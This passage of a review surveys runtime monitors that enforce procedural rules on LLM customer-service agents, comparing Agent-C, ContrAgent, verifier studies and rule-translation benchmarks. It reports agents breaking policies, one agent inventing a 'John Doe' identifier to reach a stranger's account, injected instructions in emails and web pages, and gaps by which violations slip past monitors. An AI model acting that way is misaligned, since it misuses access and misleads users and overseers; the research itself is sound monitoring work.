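Over all 199 tasks, the share of sessions in which the model kept the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Claude's starting figure was low largely because of the adversarial tasks. On the ordinary tasks, both models kept the rules in about 86% of sessions without help.

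The last column counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking the rules. It rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, which may be because the agents stopped breaking rules on some tasks they were already completing, rather than because they completed more tasks.

Weaker models gained far more. Qwen3-8B completed 11% of the retail tasks within the rules on its own, 29% with AgentSpec and 42% with Agent-C. But the solver and repeated attempts take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

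### ContrAgent: a library of contracts

ContrAgent writes each rule as an assume-guarantee contract. The assumption might be that a policy service returns valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the assumption fails, the monitor attributes the failure to the environment, not the agent. Two of the three authors are at Sponsio Labs and have a commercial interest in the results, since ContrAgent grew out of the company's open-source software for enforcing such contracts.

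Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which contains written procedures for seven customer service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that it leaves undone. The table gives success first and safety second, in per cent.

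| Constraints on the task | No guard | Procedure in the prompt | Second model judges each call | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93 / 79 | 87 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
| 3–4 | 82 / 44 | 62 / 98 | 26 / 98 | 77 / 100 |
| 5–6 | 84 / 29 | 73 / 83 | 12 / 100 | 86 / 100 |
| 7–9 | 90 / 10 | 48 / 90 | 12 / 100 | 83 / 92 |
| 10–17 | 100 / 0 | 18 / 84 | 6 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
| Mean of the seven domains | 91 / 32 | 64 / 94 | 24 / 98 | 90 / 98 |

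Without a guard, safety fell to zero as constraints were added, because the agent had more ways to violate them. With the procedure in the prompt, or with a second model as judge, the agent increasingly failed at permitted tasks. Each extra rule gives a model another chance to wrongly detect a violation. The contracts avoided both problems on the longer lists of constraints, but on the shortest lists the success rate was 78%, compared with 93% without a guard.

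A weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was just as safe with contracts, at 98%, but its success rate was only 68%. When the procedure was in its prompt instead, its safety was 45%.

These tests favoured the contracts, because Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the same procedures that determine the score. They also ran the library over 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions by 23 models on the same benchmark, and it caught only about 75%. They attribute the misses to rules the library lacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55% of 95 unsafe sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test.

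A monitor of tool calls also misses harm that involves no suspicious call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which an email or web page contained hidden instructions for the agent. A rule against sending anything to recipients who appear only in such material cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious call, and some of these attacks only changed what the agent told the user. The rule also used the benchmark's list of legitimate recipients, which an operator may not have.

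### Correct outcomes, broken procedures

Benchmarks often score an agent by the final state of a database, which does not show how the agent reached it. Xiao and colleagues therefore replayed 4,464 recorded τ²-bench sessions to check them against 37 procedural rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule in all four attempts.

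One rule accounts for almost all of this gap. The policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the sessions with a correct outcome. Without the rule, the joint scores for the three domains rise from zero to 59%, 26% and 19%. A conjunction counts this breach of form the same as a forbidden payment, so readers need to know which rules failed to interpret a joint score of zero. Other violations were more serious. For example, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful telecom sessions.

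### When contracts conflict

ContrAgent tests a library of contracts for conflicts by checking whether a single trajectory can satisfy all their assumptions and guarantees. If none can, it lists the smallest groups of contracts that conflict. Passing the test shows that the library is satisfiable, which is a weaker property than being realisable.

Suppose a shop has two rules:

- When a customer reports a double charge, the agent's next action is a refund.
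- The agent never issues a refund before a manager has approved it.

If the manager approves before the customer reports the charge, the agent can follow both rules, so the test finds no conflict. But if the customer reports the charge first, the first contract rejects every action except a refund, and the second rejects the refund. ContrAgent checks each contract separately during the session, so it also fails to detect this dead end in advance. The designer could prevent it by letting the agent respond with either a refund or a request for approval.

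Agent-C checks all its rules together and accepts a call if at least one continuation can satisfy them all; otherwise it rejects the call. That continuation may depend on other people. Suppose the agent must eventually close every refund case it opens, but may close a case only after a manager has approved it. The solver lets the agent open a case because the manager might approve it. If the manager refuses, the agent can no longer finish the session within the rules. The proof about Agent-C does not rule this out, because it covers only sessions that end normally.

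### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict these good results. It covers 2,970 sessions on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest set-up, the same model planned each step, proposed a call and checked it against the policy. If it rejected the call, it gave a reason and tried again. The check stopped up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Sessions with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title.

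The results without a verifier put this in a different light:

| Model and domain | Tasks completed, no verifier → policy verifier | Completed without a violation, no verifier → policy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

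There were hardly any safe successes before the verifier was added, so it did not turn safe successes into failures, but we still need to explain why it added so few.

The benchmark is not the reason, because Kamath and colleagues used the same 165 ordinary tasks, and with Agent-C the even smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42% of the retail tasks and 39% of the airline tasks within the rules. The simulated customers may have made some difference, since Kamath and colleagues simulated them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model.

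Rule coverage explains much more. In about 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail sessions, the agent used a made-up identifier. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, for instance, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The auditors counted this as a violation. But the verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity, because the agent can't identify anyone without one. Made-up identifiers got through in nearly every session, so they can hardly be among the violations that the verifier stopped 94% of the time.

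Sah and colleagues propose but did not test a stricter check, which would reject any identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result. The two studies also count violations differently. Agent-C's published rule for order details requires an earlier lookup that succeeded and found the owner of the order, but it does not forbid looking up an invented name.

The effect of feedback is less clear. All three systems give the agent some information about why a call failed, and ContrAgent can also name the call that the agent should make instead. None of the studies compared the same blocks with and without an explanation. Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely succeeded after a rejection, but success was also rare without one. Sessions with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with neither.

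Dantas and colleagues read the study as evidence that agents look for other unsafe routes when a monitor blocks them. The "John Doe" lookup does not support this, because that agent had no verifier and nothing had blocked it.

### Which rules help

Reddy and colleagues tested a simpler guard made of four short programs, or *gates*, each of which checks one airline rule before the agent changes the database. With GPT-4o mini, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The GPT-5.2 experiment had 250 runs in each condition and was not repeated, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

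Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the cancellation gate, which rejected 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 rejections. Reddy and colleagues also tested removing each gate in turn from a set of five. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, but removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6, even though one of those had made no wrong rejections. Differences this small may be due to chance. Still, a correct rule can lower the success rate if the agent cannot find a permitted way forward. On one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and never succeeded.

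The gates brought no gain in τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls.

GPT-5.2 is the newest agent in any of these enforcement studies, so the studies do not show how often the models of late 2026 break such rules without a guard, or how well those models recover when a monitor blocks them.

### Mistakes in translation

Each of these monitors enforces a formula that someone has to translate from the policy, and the translation can easily be inaccurate. In Agent-C's refund example, the shop's policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". On its own, the formula would allow a refund to a stranger's card. Another rule or the tool itself may prevent this, but the solver checks only the formula.

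Language models now do much of the translation. Dantas and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, on which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These figures are for descriptions of planning problems, not temporal logic.

When rules are translated into temporal logic, the propositions tend to cause more errors than the operators. *GinSign* (2025) reports that specialised translators got the operators right in 95% to 100% of cases, but the best of them managed only 39% to 74% when each proposition also had to refer to the right thing in the system. For example, a translator might write "no refund until check" correctly but connect "refund" to the tool that quotes a refund instead of the one that pays it, so the monitor would let every early payment through. The same kind of error was the main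 problem in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where GPT-4o translated only 14.7% of requirements correctly even after seeing five examples.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as formulas got longer, as their operators became more deeply nested, and as their automata gained states. The length of the original natural-language sentence had a less consistent effect.

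Newer models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports useful accuracy from current models with only a few examples in the prompt, though they still tended to drop half of a two-part rule. For example, given a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen, they often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (November 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that, without special training, only large models in the cloud are accurate enough to use.

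If a translator gets each rule right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it has only a 47% chance of getting every rule right in a library of 37, the size of ContrAgent's for τ²-bench. Xiao and colleagues limit this risk by restricting the model to a fixed vocabulary of propositions and translating each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C, and Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same with them as with the hand-written ones. This is encouraging, but the generated rules could still contain a misreading that none of the 115 tasks exposed.

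### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale used in medical research. Seven received the lowest grade, Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance. Most of the seven rest on a single study each, and all come from narrow settings.

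The other two claims received a Moderate grade. One is that none of the 16 agents tested on a broad safety benchmark in 2024 scored above 60%. The other is that language models produce well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, though well-formed formulas may not mean what their authors intended.

Even these grades may be too high. GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. When they repeated their search in September 2026 to check how consistently they had selected studies, they found only 13 of the original 38, along with ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.
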